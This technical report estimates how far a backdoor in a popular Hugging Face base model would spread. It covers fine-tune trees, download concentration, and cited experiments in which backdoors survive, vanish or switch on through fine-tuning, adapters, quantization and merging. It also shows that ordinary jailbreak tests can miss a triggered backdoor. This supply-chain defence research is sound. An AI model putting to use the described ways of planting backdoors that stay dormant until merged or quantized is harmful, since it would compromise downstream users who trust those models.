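A root in this table is any model that isn't itself a recorded fine-tune. Roots have 150,150 direct fine-tunes, and all later generations combined contain 40,922, so the ratio of later to direct fine-tunes is also 0.27. On average, a root with 1,000 direct fine-tunes would have about 270 more in later generations, so most of the reach through fine-tuning is direct.

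Laufer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using structural virality, the average number of links between two members of a tree. The measure comes from research on how content spreads online. If every derivative comes straight from the root, any two derivatives are two links apart, so the average stays just below 2 however large the tree is. Many trees on the Hub have low values, which means they are mostly one model with many direct derivatives.

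Most derivatives are close to their root, even though the average chain in Chen and colleagues' study has a length of 6. The study counts every route from a root to a model without children as a separate chain, and merges multiply the routes. Merges are only 2% of derived models, but they are the most common operation in 48.5% of the chains. A few heavily merged families contain a great many routes, which makes the typical route long.

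Some chains are very long, however. The longest in Chen and colleagues' data has 40 links and runs from c4ai-command-r-v01, a language model from Cohere, to command-r-1-layer. The latter's name suggests that somebody removed layers from the network a few at a time and uploaded each result. If so, the chain is one person's experiment rather than 40 separate projects. Ma and colleagues also found chains of more than 15 links below GPT-2 and T5-small, two older language models.

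### What the average of 0.27 hides

Most fine-tunes have no descendants. The average is 0.27 because a few have many, such as the two from which most of the granite-3.1 tree descends. Across all types of derivative, only 24,464 of the 540,838 derived models in Chen and colleagues' snapshot (4.5%) have a derivative of their own.

Whole trees differ just as much. Qwen1.5-0.5B has about 0.002 indirect derivatives for each direct one, while Llama-3.1-8B has at least 2.4. These ratios include all types of derivative, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.27, but they show that a Hub-wide multiplier could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

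Many of Llama-3.1-8B's indirect derivatives probably come through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own version trained to follow instructions. A publisher normally makes such a version before releasing either model, so if an attacker replaced the base model's files after release, the instruction-tuned version and everything made from it would still have clean weights. All of these models would be exposed if the backdoor was already in the base when Meta started the instruction training.

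Model families also differ by type of model. Complexity Thoughts, a newsletter on complex systems, notes in a commentary on *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that language models form deep, varied families with many merges and quantizations, while makers of image generators have turned increasingly to adapters. The newsletter adds that the cause can't be determined from these patterns alone, since the communities also differ in model design, tasks, software and computing costs. A list of direct derivatives may be almost complete for an image generator, but for a language model of moderate size, the indirect ones deserve most of the attention.

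Undeclared links also bias the average, probably downwards, because they break long chains into shorter ones.

### Downloads

Downloads are concentrated on the models at the top of the trees. Chen and colleagues found that the 31% of models with a declared relative receive 88% of all downloads. Models with children receive 82% and models with a parent receive 15%. These two groups overlap, because some derivatives have children, and subtraction gives the size of each part:

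| Group | Models | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Roots of trees | 25,184 | 73% |
| Derivatives with children | 24,464 | 9% |
| Derivatives without children | 516,374 | 6% |
| Models with no declared relatives | 1,251,376 | 12% |

The percentages are approximate because they come from rounded figures. Some 25,000 roots receive almost three quarters of downloads, while half a million derivatives without children receive about 6%. Chen and colleagues also divided each chain into three equal parts and found that models in the first part averaged 469,382 downloads, compared with 1,029 in the last.

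*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads on Hugging Face, found that models with two or more rounds of derivation receive 7% of downloads. It defines derivation somewhat differently, including additional pre-training, but its result also suggests that people mostly download base models and their direct derivatives.

If a popular base model were compromised, more people would therefore probably get the backdoor by downloading the base itself than by downloading a derivative. The two routes overlap, because some downloads of the base come from people loading an adapter.

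### Concentration in 2026

The figures so far are from mid-2025, when the ten largest trees were slowly losing their share of the Hub's linked models. Based on Chen and colleagues' weekly figures, that share fell from roughly 34% in March to about 32% in July. Chen and colleagues describe a rich-get-richer pattern because 18% of new linked models each week joined one of these trees, but that was below the trees' existing share, so they were growing more slowly than the rest.

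The published counts for 2026 are by publisher or model family, not by checkpoint. Hugging Face reported 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the Hub in August, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research (2026). Google is second with 82,506, and Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized models and copies prepared for fine-tuning, is third. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000.

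Some news outlets report that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives. Fortune (2026) attributes that number to Alibaba, which was describing Qwen's whole ecosystem. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, distinguishes it from the 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face. An estimate limited to the Hub should use the smaller figure.

Qwen has led since mid-2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. It would still lead Google without the possibly automated uploads described above. If all the models in the Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B trees are still online and part of the 2026 count, they make up about 42% of Qwen's total. Removing them, and the gemma-2b tree from Google's total, would leave about 88,000 for Qwen and 59,000 for Google.

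Qwen derivatives' share of the Hub seems to have risen slightly during 2026. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives a total of 2.96 million public models, up from 2.43 million, so Qwen derivatives make up 5.1% of the Hub. According to Constellation Research, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year. Subtracting these leaves about 110,000 at the start of January, or roughly 4.5% of the Hub if the 2.43 million total refers to that date. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* cites a count of more than 113,000 from a March Hugging Face analysis, close to this estimate.

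Qwen's share combines the derivatives of more than 460 models that Alibaba has released, so it can rise without any single checkpoint becoming more dangerous. The family total would be the right measure for a compromise that affected all of those models, for example through Alibaba's training process or publishing account, but it is far too large for a backdoor in one checkpoint. Newer counts by checkpoint would be needed to tell whether the largest individual trees have continued to lose share since mid-2025.

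Derivatives also concentrate on intermediaries such as Unsloth, which ranks between Google and Meta and so should have between about 58,000 and 82,000 derivatives, if the report counted all three in the same way. Many of Unsloth's models are themselves copies of Qwen models, so Hugging Face evidently credits at least some derivatives to their immediate parent's publisher, and Qwen's total probably leaves out some of its descendants. An attacker could therefore reach many models by compromising one popular intermediary, without touching the original publisher's files.

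Qwen also leads in downloads. Fortune reports more than 3 billion downloads in six months for Qwen, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The Qwen figure comes from Alibaba and the other two from Hugging Face, so the periods and methods may differ. *The ATOM Report* supports the ranking, at least for small models. Seven of the ten most downloaded models it lists with 1 to 5 billion weights are Qwen models, led by Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct with 206.8 million downloads.

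These figures don't count users. Diario TI points out that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one person or automated tool can produce many downloads, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the model.

The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of all repositories on the Hub, about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. Picklee's *Hugging Face State of Open Source Spring 2026*, a Korean summary of Hugging Face's March report, reports that the top 200 models account for 49.6%. Chen and colleagues' data group models by their place in a tree rather than by popularity, so a direct comparison with these figures can't show whether downloads have become more concentrated.

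The most downloaded models are mostly old. No model published in 2026 is among the top 25, and 13 of the 25 date from 2022. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing texts, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. A list of checkpoints to protect would miss some of the most heavily used models on the Hub if it included only recent releases or only the models with the most derivatives.

The mix of derivatives may also have shifted since mid-2025. The AI Wire reports that repositories declaring the GGUF format grew by 464% over seven months, while those declaring Transformers, Hugging Face's main software library for running models, grew by 16%. Some of this growth may come from better labelling. Qwen itself published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF versions of its models, so other people made nearly all of these quantizations. If the trend is real, quantizations will make up more of any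 tree than the 19% measured in 2025, and estimates of the blast radius will depend more on whether a backdoor survives quantization.

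## Which derivatives would still carry the backdoor

Whether a derivative still carries its base's backdoor depends on how its maker changed the weights and how the attacker built the backdoor. To measure this, researchers plant a backdoor in a model, change the model as an ordinary user might, and test the trigger again. The trigger's success rate after these changes ranges from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same kind of derivative.

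A backdoor in a base model can be active or dormant. An active backdoor already works in the published checkpoint, though later changes to the weights may weaken it. A dormant backdoor does not respond to its trigger until somebody fine-tunes, quantizes or merges the model. If the backdoor is active, an investigator can estimate how many derivatives carry it by multiplying the number exposed by the fraction in which it survives. This method fails for a dormant backdoor, because the base model can pass every test while its derivatives are affected.

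### Fine-tunes

Most fine-tuning data don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning usually doesn't teach the model to stop responding to it. But fine-tuning still changes the weights that the backdoor depends on, which can erase the backdoor as a side effect.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger instead of a word or phrase. Once the input passed a set length, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. The researchers planted this backdoor using programming examples, and it worked every time on inputs a few words over the limit. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the attack worked about 40% of the time. The backdoored model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

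This result comes from one model and one later task, and it may be specific to length triggers. Some news articles in the training data were probably long enough to set off the backdoor, and pairing them with normal answers would work against it. A rare trigger phrase would hardly ever appear in someone else's training data.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) compared four backdoors in language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They attached the backdoors to one task, judging whether a text is positive or negative. They then fine-tuned each model twice, first on clean examples of that task and then on programming and maths problems mixed with more clean examples. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the three models.

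| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B: at release | After round 1 | After round 2 | LLaMA3.2-1B: at release | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 46% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 17% | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same fine-tuning wiped out BadNet, a simple, older backdoor, but left intact P-Trojan, which the researchers designed to persist. A survival rate for fine-tuning therefore means little without the name of the backdoor.

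Cui and colleagues also report "persistence", the attack success rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate at release. BadEdit has a persistence of 98% on the Qwen model, but its trigger works on only about half of inputs. P-Trojan started at a 100% success rate, so its persistence equals its success rate after fine-tuning, which is 99% to 100% on all three models.

P-Trojan's attack success rate fell to 67% when the researchers left the sentiment examples out of the second round on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Someone who fine-tunes a model from the Hub has no reason to include examples of whatever task an unknown attacker chose, so 67% is probably a better guide to ordinary derivatives than 99% or 100%. In the other variations, the success rate stayed at 100%, both after training on a closely related task, rating texts on a five-level scale, and through both rounds when the researchers attached the backdoor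 to maths problems instead.

Fine-tuning can also activate a dormant backdoor. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Yukun Chen et al., 2026) describes a backdoor called SMOKE, designed to stay dormant until somebody merges the model. (The hub study cited earlier is by Ziqian Chen et al.) Once SMOKE is active, the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The researchers tested it with 120 such requests.

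SMOKE stayed dormant in a compromised Llama-3.1-8B after one light fine-tuning pass over 1,000 instruction-following examples. The model answered one of 120 requests (0.83%) whether or not the trigger was present. In a compromised Qwen-3.5-9B, however, one pass over 200 examples of safe answers raised the attack success rate from 0% to 95.83%, although the model still refused every request without the trigger. The second test used a different model, different data and larger training steps, so it isn't clear which of these differences activated the backdoor.

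*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect produced on purpose in vision encoders, models that turn images into numbers for other software to use. The backdoor is dormant in the published encoder and becomes active after clean fine-tuning of all the weights, with attack success rates of up to 97%. The attacker has to guess the kind of task in advance, and the researchers don't claim that the backdoor carries over to unrelated tasks. It might therefore affect only the encoder's derivatives for that kind of task.

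As with the spam filter earlier, a test should leave out inputs that would get the attacker's answer anyway. Jin and colleagues tested an older backdoor, Latent, on medical images, with "no tumor" as the attacker's intended answer. The fine-tuned model gave that answer for 57% of the images with the trigger, but the trigger changed the answer to "no tumor" for only 1.9% of the images that showed a tumor. At a threshold of 50%, an investigator who relied on the first figure would count this model as affected, even though its backdoor barely works.

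### Adapters

An adapter runs on top of its unmodified base, so the whole backdoor is still present, though the adapter's weights could interfere with it. This suggests that a backdoor should survive adapter training at least as well as full fine-tuning, but none of the experiments described here measured an attack success rate for an adapter trained on a compromised base.

The closest measurement comes from Cui and colleagues, who froze part of the model during the second round of fine-tuning. P-Trojan stayed at 100% in the partly frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 67% when they updated all the weights on the same data. The partly frozen model solved 9.8% of the programming problems, against 45.8% for the fully trained one, so the backdoor may have survived partly because the training had little effect.

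An older result for image models is similar. According to Jin and colleagues, the Latent backdoor has an attack success rate of 99% when part of the encoder stays frozen, and 0% when the user trains every layer.

Partial freezing is only an analogy for adapter training, because an adapter can change the output of many layers even though the weights underneath stay fixed. Wen and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate for LoRA, a common type of adapter, but they started with a clean base and planted the backdoor during adapter training, so their figure doesn't measure whether a backdoor already in the base would survive.

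The missing number matters most for image generators such as FLUX.1-dev. Most of their derivatives seem to be adapters, so the estimate would depend mostly on that number.

### Quantizations

Rounding to 8 bits changes each weight only slightly, so an active backdoor should usually survive it. Survival is less certain with coarser rounding. The measurements available here cover dormant backdoors that quantization switches on, rather than ones that were already active.

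In SMOKE, Yukun Chen and colleagues converted the compromised Llama-3.1-8B to INT8, an 8-bit integer format. The quantized model answered 91.67% of 120 harmful requests with the trigger, up from 0% before quantization, but it also answered 72.50% without the trigger. The trigger added only 19 percentage points, so quantization had mostly damaged the model's refusals in general. Anyone who tested the quantized model with ordinary harmful requests would have noticed the problem.

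*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors triggered by quantization itself. One affects models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the models never confused friend and foe in the tests. After quantization, they often translated "enemy" as "ally" and vice versa. The researchers prepared this backdoor for INT8 and also tested it in three 4-bit formats. The table gives the share of friend-or-foe terms that each quantized model reversed.

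| Model | INT8 | NF4 (4-bit) | INT4 (4-bit) | FP4 (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 84% | 46% | 5% | 5% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 86% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

NF4, INT4 and FP4 all use 4 bits per weight but round weights to different values. For the first model, the backdoor was nine times as strong in NF4 as in the other two formats. For the second, it nearly vanished in all three. It would therefore be wrong to use one survival rate for all 4-bit quantizations, even within a single tree. In a separate experiment, the researchers apparently targeted NF4 directly, and the NF4 versions reversed 82% and 85% of the terms. An attacker who correctly guesses which format most people will use can therefore do far more damage than one would expect from these low figures.

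The attack uses no trigger in the input, so every user of an affected quantization would get the wrong translations, even if the attacker never queried the model. These percentages are therefore not attack success rates in the usual sense.

Dardini and colleagues also warn that ratios of scores can mislead. They made two small language models that drift towards right-wing framing when quantized, and scored the drift on a scale where 1 is neutral. Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.288 in INT8 and 0.877 in NF4. The second score is on the other side of neutral, so none of the rightward drift survived in NF4. Dividing it by the first gives 0.68, which could be misread as two thirds of the effect surviving.

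Neither study tested GGUF files, which come in several precisions with their own rounding methods. The 4-bit formats above differed, so a figure for one format may not hold for another.

### Merges

Merging tools usually start from a base that all the parents share and add the changes that each parent made to it:

merged weights = base + *λ* × (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ)

Here each change is a parent's weights minus the base's, *n* is the number of parents and *λ* sets how much of the changes to add. Setting *λ* to 1/*n* gives a plain average of the parents, while setting it to 1 adds every change at full strength. This basic method is called Task Arithmetic. Two popular variants drop some changes before adding the rest. TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicts where parents' changes point in opposite directions, and DARE drops changes at random.

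The measurement closest to an ordinary merge uses an active backdoor. Yukun Chen and colleagues adapted Merge Hijacking, an earlier backdoor designed to survive merging, and put it in one parent model. Before merging, its attack success rate was 90.83% in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers then merged the compromised model with one or two clean models from the same base.

| Merge | Task Arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
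|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one clean partner | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two clean partners | 7% | 92% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, one clean partner | 87% | 89% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B, two clean partners | 1% | 92% | 0% |

The backdoor survived every merging method when the compromised model was merged with one clean model, but only TIES when it was merged with two. The researchers' own SMOKE backdoor was harder to dilute, but its survival also depended on the merging method. They merged a compromised Qwen-3.5-9B with up to six clean models that other people had published on the Hub. When they averaged the models, the attack success rate was 92% for two models in total, 88% for three, 17% for four, 4% for five and 0% for six or seven. When they added the models' changes at full strength, the rate stayed between 93% and 96% at every merge size. The merges of six and seven models were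 damaged in other ways, and the merge of seven answered 92.5% of harmful requests even without the trigger.

A merge of four models could have an attack success rate of 17% or 95%, depending on a setting that the Hub's list of parents doesn't show. Some model cards include the full recipe, and an investigator should look for it before assigning a rate.

All these tests put the backdoor in one parent and left the common base clean. If the base itself is compromised, dilution should work differently. Let *b* be the difference between the compromised base and the clean one, and suppose two fine-tunes of the compromised base add changes *t*₁ and *t*₂. Their average is:

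½(clean base + *b* + *t*₁) + ½(clean base + *b* + *t*₂) = clean base + *b* + ½(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

When two models derived from the compromised base are averaged, the backdoor's part, *b*, stays at full strength because both parents contain it. If the second parent came from the clean base, the average would contain only ½*b*. The low survival rates for large merges are therefore relevant when a compromised model is merged with clean relatives, such as fine-tunes that predate the attack, but they could badly understate survival when all the parents come from the compromised base. This reasoning is based on arithmetic, not measurement, and a parent's own fine-tuning might have weakened the backdoor before the merge.

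### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn the teacher's behaviour without receiving any of its weights. Ziqian Chen and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face add a relation type for distillation, since none of the existing types fits.

One of the clean models in the SMOKE merges is called Qwen3.5-9B-Claude-Opus-4.6-Distill, which suggests that its maker started from Qwen3.5-9B and trained it on outputs from Anthropic's Claude. It belongs to Qwen's tree because Qwen supplied the weights. Neither a search starting from Claude nor a comparison of weights would link it to Claude.

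Whether a backdoor passes to the student probably depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a rare phrase that never appears in the prompts, the teacher behaves normally and the student sees no backdoored outputs to copy. A trigger that ordinary inputs can satisfy, such as the length trigger in MetaBackdoor, could put the attacker's intended outputs into the training data. Yukun Chen and colleagues cite earlier research on backdoors designed to appear when a model is distilled. The blast radius as defined here excludes distilled students, so it could miss some models that carry the behaviour.

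### The test of 105 real parent–child links

Ziqian Chen and colleagues are the only ones of these researchers to compare real parents on the Hub with their real children on a larger scale. They chose heavily downloaded models and tested 105 links, but for ordinary weaknesses instead of backdoors. They measured three rates:

- Hallucination: how often the model adds unsupported claims when it summarizes a news article.
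- Jailbreak: how often it complies with harmful requests.
- Prompt injection: how often it obeys instructions that somebody has slipped into the text it is working on.

Of the 105 links, 75 were fine-tunes or adapters. The researchers classed 19 of these as supervised fine-tuning, which trains all the weights on labelled examples, and 16 as methods that train only a few weights, such as adapters. The other 40 used less common or undocumented methods. The table gives the median change from parent to child in percentage points, with the range, excluding some outliers, in brackets.

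| Weakness | Supervised fine-tuning (19) | Adapters and similar (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −6 (−21 to +7) | 0 (−1 to 0) |
| Jailbreak | −3 (−15 to +36) | −4 (−9 to +1) |
| Prompt injection | +22 (+16 to +36) | 0 (−8 to +3) |

Models made with adapters stayed close to their parent models, while fully fine-tuned models often ended up far from theirs. This fits the idea that adapters preserve more of the base model's behaviour, good or bad.

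For quantization, the researchers compared four models with their 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions mostly stayed close to the originals, but hallucination tended to rise at 2 bits. The paper's introduction describes an increase in jailbreaks at 2 bits, but its detailed results describe a sudden drop in many cases, especially for two small models. The eight merged models were rarely near the average of their parents. They tended to match either the best or the worst parent, and it was hard to predict which.

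These results are only indirect evidence about backdoors. Nearly all language models hallucinate and give in to some jailbreaks, even those with no common ancestor, so a child may resemble its parent on these tests without having inherited anything from it. Fine-tuning also often targets these behaviours, for instance by training a model to refuse harmful requests, whereas the maker of a derivative doesn't know that a backdoor exists. A backdoor also differs from hallucinations in that an attacker can design it to survive, as Cui and colleagues did.

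Ordinary tests can also miss a backdoor. Ziqian Chen and colleagues took their harmful requests from a public collection called AdvBench, as did the SMOKE researchers. The SMOKE researchers' merge of the compromised Qwen-3.5-9B with one clean model refused all 120 requests without the trigger and answered 115 of them with it. The usual jailbreak test, run without the trigger, would make it look like one of the safest models on the Hub.

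### Why a 40% attack success rate doesn't mean 40% of derivatives

The MetaBackdoor result of about 40% describes one fine-tuned model in which the trigger works on about 40% of inputs. It would be a mistake to conclude that 40% of a base's fine-tunes are affected. Suppose a compromised base has 1,000 fine-tunes whose attack success rates average 40%. The number affected depends on how the rates are spread:

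| Rates among the 1,000 fine-tunes | Affected at a 50% threshold | Affected at a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All at 40% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 at 100%, 600 at 0% | 400 | 400 |
| 500 at 70%, 500 at 10% | 500 | 500 |

The average is the same in every row, but the number of derivatives affected ranges from none to all. To estimate that number, a researcher would have to test many derivatives of the same compromised base and count how many pass the threshold.

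A trigger that works only 40% of the time can still be dangerous, because an attacker who can query the model repeatedly needs it to work only once. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a threshold of 50% may still be too lenient where one success does serious harm.

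### Why rates from successive steps don't multiply

Many derivatives are two or more steps from the base, such as a quantization of a fine-tune. Multiplying a backdoor's attack success rates after each step alone doesn't reliably give its rate after both, because both steps change the same weights and the second starts from the weights the first produced. Rates of 80% and 50% would imply 40% after both only if each step disabled the trigger on a random share of inputs, independently of the other step.

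The SMOKE tests on Qwen-3.5-9B include the same two steps, merging and fine-tuning, in both orders. The merge used Task Arithmetic with one clean model, and the fine-tuning was the pass over 200 safe answers described above.

| Steps | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Fine-tune only | 95.83% |
| Merge only | 95.83% |
| Fine-tune, then merge | 94.16% |
| Merge, then fine-tune | 25.00% |

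Multiplying the two single-step rates gives 92% for either order, which is close for the first order but 67 points too high for the second. With TIES the two orders gave 94% and 20%, and with DARE they gave 95% and 3%. Fine-tuning activated the backdoor when it was dormant and suppressed it when it was already active, so no single survival rate for fine-tuning could describe both cases.

Active backdoors can behave in the same way. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, BadNet-CE fell to 4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B after the first round of fine-tuning, then rose to 17% after the second. Multiplying by a survival rate after each round can't reproduce this rise. P-Trojan, however, hardly changed when the researchers reversed the two rounds, ending at 98% instead of 100%.

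A low rate partway down a chain therefore doesn't rule out the backdoor in the models below it. The best evidence for a two-step derivative is a measurement of both steps together, in the order they were applied. Without that measurement, giving a range is more honest than multiplying the rates for the separate steps. This is less of a problem for full fine-tunes, since most of them are made directly from a root model.

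### Testing one backdoor across a whole tree

The most useful experiment for estimating how far a backdoor would spread would follow one through the varied training recipes of a real model tree. None of the experiments above does this. The SMOKE tests come closest in using models published by third parties, but those were clean models merged with the compromised one, not descendants of it. Cui and colleagues put one backdoor through several kinds of fine-tuning, all of their own design. Ziqian Chen and colleagues tested real descendants but had no backdoor to look for.

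A researcher could plant a harmless backdoor in a private copy of a popular base model, draw a random sample of the model's real derivatives, and repeat each maker's recipe on the compromised copy. Testing the trigger on the rebuilt models would give an estimate of the share of derivatives that keep the backdoor, which can't be calculated from existing studies. The estimate would be imprecise if the sample were small. If 12 out of 20 derivatives kept the backdoor, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 81%.

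Finding out how each derivative was trained would be harder. In Ziqian Chen and colleagues' sample of popular text-generation models, only 11 of the 41 models labelled as fine-tunes named a training dataset. The researcher would have to guess the data for the rest or leave them out, and if they were left out, the well-documented models might not be typical of the base model's derivatives.

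## From affected models to applications

After identifying the derivatives in which a backdoor probably still works, an investigator has to find the applications that run them. Nobody keeps a register of these applications, so the usual method is to search for each model's name where developers publish their work, mainly on Hugging Face Spaces and the code-sharing site GitHub. These searches don't cover applications inside companies or hosted services, so they miss an unknown part of the backdoor's spread.

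The search has to cover every affected derivative as well as the base, because an application's code normally names only the model it loads. Ma and colleagues found that 42.8% of the models used directly by the Spaces in their dataset were fine-tunes of another model. A search for the base's name alone would miss applications that use such fine-tunes. Some programs that use an adapter load the base by name and then add the adapter, so a search for either name finds them. Others include only the adapter's name, and the software looks up the base, so a search for the base's name would miss them.

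Some applications run several affected models. If *S*(*m*) is the set of applications that run model *m*, the number of affected applications is the size of the combined set, with each application counted once:

applications = |*S*(*m*₁) ∪ *S*(*m*₂) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*m*ₖ)|

Adding up the number of Spaces linked to each affected model gives too high a total, because a Space linked to several of the models is counted several times. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models that security scanners had flagged as unsafe. They found 1,766 links between a flagged model and a Space but only 1,239 different Spaces, so the sum would have been 43% too high.

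### Spaces

A Space is often a demo that visitors can try in their browser, and its page can list the models it uses. In Ma and colleagues' snapshot of July 18, 2025, 2,008 of the 3,859 Spaces listed their models. Of the 2,975 models listed, 2,059 were listed for only one Space. FLUX.1-dev was listed for 64 Spaces, and clip-vit-large-patch14, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, was listed for 60.

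Even FLUX.1-dev therefore appeared in only about 3% of the Spaces that declared their models. If it were equally common among the 1,851 Spaces that declared none, its total would be about 123, but some of those Spaces may not run any model from the Hub. A Space can also use a model without naming it. For example, some image generators contain clip-vit-large-patch14, which processes the prompt, and a Space that runs one of these may list only the generator.

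These numbers can't be reliably scaled up to the whole Hub because the sample doesn't look random. Most of its 36 categories contain roughly 130 Spaces each, which suggests that the researchers took a similar number from each. Applying FLUX.1-dev's share of the sample to all 1.5 million Spaces would therefore give an unreliable estimate, about 25,000. The number of Spaces is also a poor guide to the number of people who use them, because Spaces differ greatly in popularity. In the sample, 2,498 had 50 likes or fewer and only 1.7% had more than 1,000.

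Most derivatives probably have no Space. Ma and colleagues' crawler added 106,236 models by following fine-tuning links, and none of the sampled Spaces had declared any of them. Nguyen and colleagues queried Hugging Face's Spaces interface for all their flagged models and found 3.9% in at least one Space. Assuming one application per affected derivative would therefore be very inaccurate, at least for public demonstrations.

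### Code, packages and container images

Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for each model's exact name, including the account that published it, and downloaded every matching file. This method takes little effort, but it misses names that a program assembles while running, copies under another name, and private repositories. It also turns up code that nobody uses in a product. The flagged model with the most matches was a tiny image generator that Hugging Face publishes for testing software. It appeared in 350 repositories, mostly in automated tests.

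Some repositories also publish packages, which other developers can install without reading the source code. Nguyen and colleagues found 185 packages from 111 repositories that mention a flagged model. Most are container images, which bundle a program with the software it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. Companies often run their products from these images.

The researchers linked packages to models through the repository, so they didn't establish that each image contains the model. An image may include the weights, or only the model's name and download the weights when it starts. A repository may also publish several packages, only one of which uses the model. An investigator could check by unpacking an image and comparing the hash of each weight file (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the hashes of the affected models' files. This would also find renamed copies,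 but not quantized or converted ones, because any change to a file's contents changes its hash.

The search on GitHub leaves out packages that developers distribute elsewhere. For example, Spark NLP, an open-source text-processing library, offers a sentiment classifier that it describes as adapted from Hugging Face (*Multilingual distilbert_base_multilingual_cased_sentiments_student_pr_1_pipeline*, 2025). The library has replaced the hyphens in the model's name with underscores, added a suffix and put the files in its own storage. A search for the exact original name would not match that page, and the Hub wouldn't count downloads from that storage.

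### What a download count measures

Download counts can include private users, who have to get the model from somewhere, but they are an unreliable way to fill these gaps. The Hub counts requests rather than users, and the count can be far too low as well as too high.

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the Hub counts every request for one or more "query files" chosen for each model. The default is config.json, a small file that describes the model's structure. The Hub counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for details about it. A program that keeps a copy of the model and checks for a newer version each time it starts could therefore add to the count without downloading any weights. The published rule for models doesn't group repeated requests, whereas the stricter rule for datasets, described in Hugging Face's *Datasets Download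 Stats*, counts everything fetched from one internet address within five minutes as a single download.

Some invented cases show how far the count can stray. They assume that each complete download makes one counted request.

| What happens | Downloads counted | People served |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests fetch a model on a fresh machine 50 times a day for 30 days | 1,500 | 0 |
| A company downloads a model once and runs it for its customers | 1 | 100,000 |
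| A user fetches only the weight file and skips config.json | 0 | 1 |
| A user copies a whole repository with eight GGUF files | 8 | 1 |

The third case explains a common complaint from uploaders. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, one respondent points out that code that fetches only the weights can bypass the counted file. The fourth case arises because a special rule for GGUF counts every GGUF file. Hugging Face says most people download only one GGUF file from a repository, so this should be a minor problem.

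The Hub's download counts miss use through mirrors, which are copies of a model on other servers. One download from the Hub can supply a mirror that serves thousands of people. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) compared Hugging Face with four other hubs: ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. A copy on any of these would have a separate download count, or none.

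The period also matters, because the Hub's ordinary download figure covers the last 30 days, while a separate figure covers all time. Even the all-time figure can fall. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), another forum thread, reports that the all-time count for Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million between June 8 and June 13, 2026. The count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell 10.4% over the same days. A reply, apparently from Hugging Face's staff, said this was a known issue that the team was working on, but didn't give the cause. An investigator who subtracts one day's total from the next to measure new downloads could get a negative number.

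Download counts can still help to decide which affected models to examine first. They can't be converted into a number of applications.

### Private deployments and hosted services

A company that runs a model on its own servers leaves almost no public trace. Its code is private, it may have downloaded the weights only once, and it has no reason to announce which model it uses. These private deployments are the largest gap in any estimate of the applications at risk, and none of the studies described here measures them.

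The company itself may not know whether it runs an affected model. According to Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*, an organisation can see how much data each member has downloaded and when they last did so, but not which repositories, revisions or files they fetched. The company would have to search its own machines to find out.

Hugging Face's usage data could help the publisher of a compromised base trace some of its direct users. *Publisher Analytics* describes download figures for each repository, available on paid plans, and the forum thread about falling counts mentions logs of individual requests on the most expensive plan. But this data covers only what that publisher has released. Most derivatives belong to other accounts, and requests to a mirror never reach the Hub.

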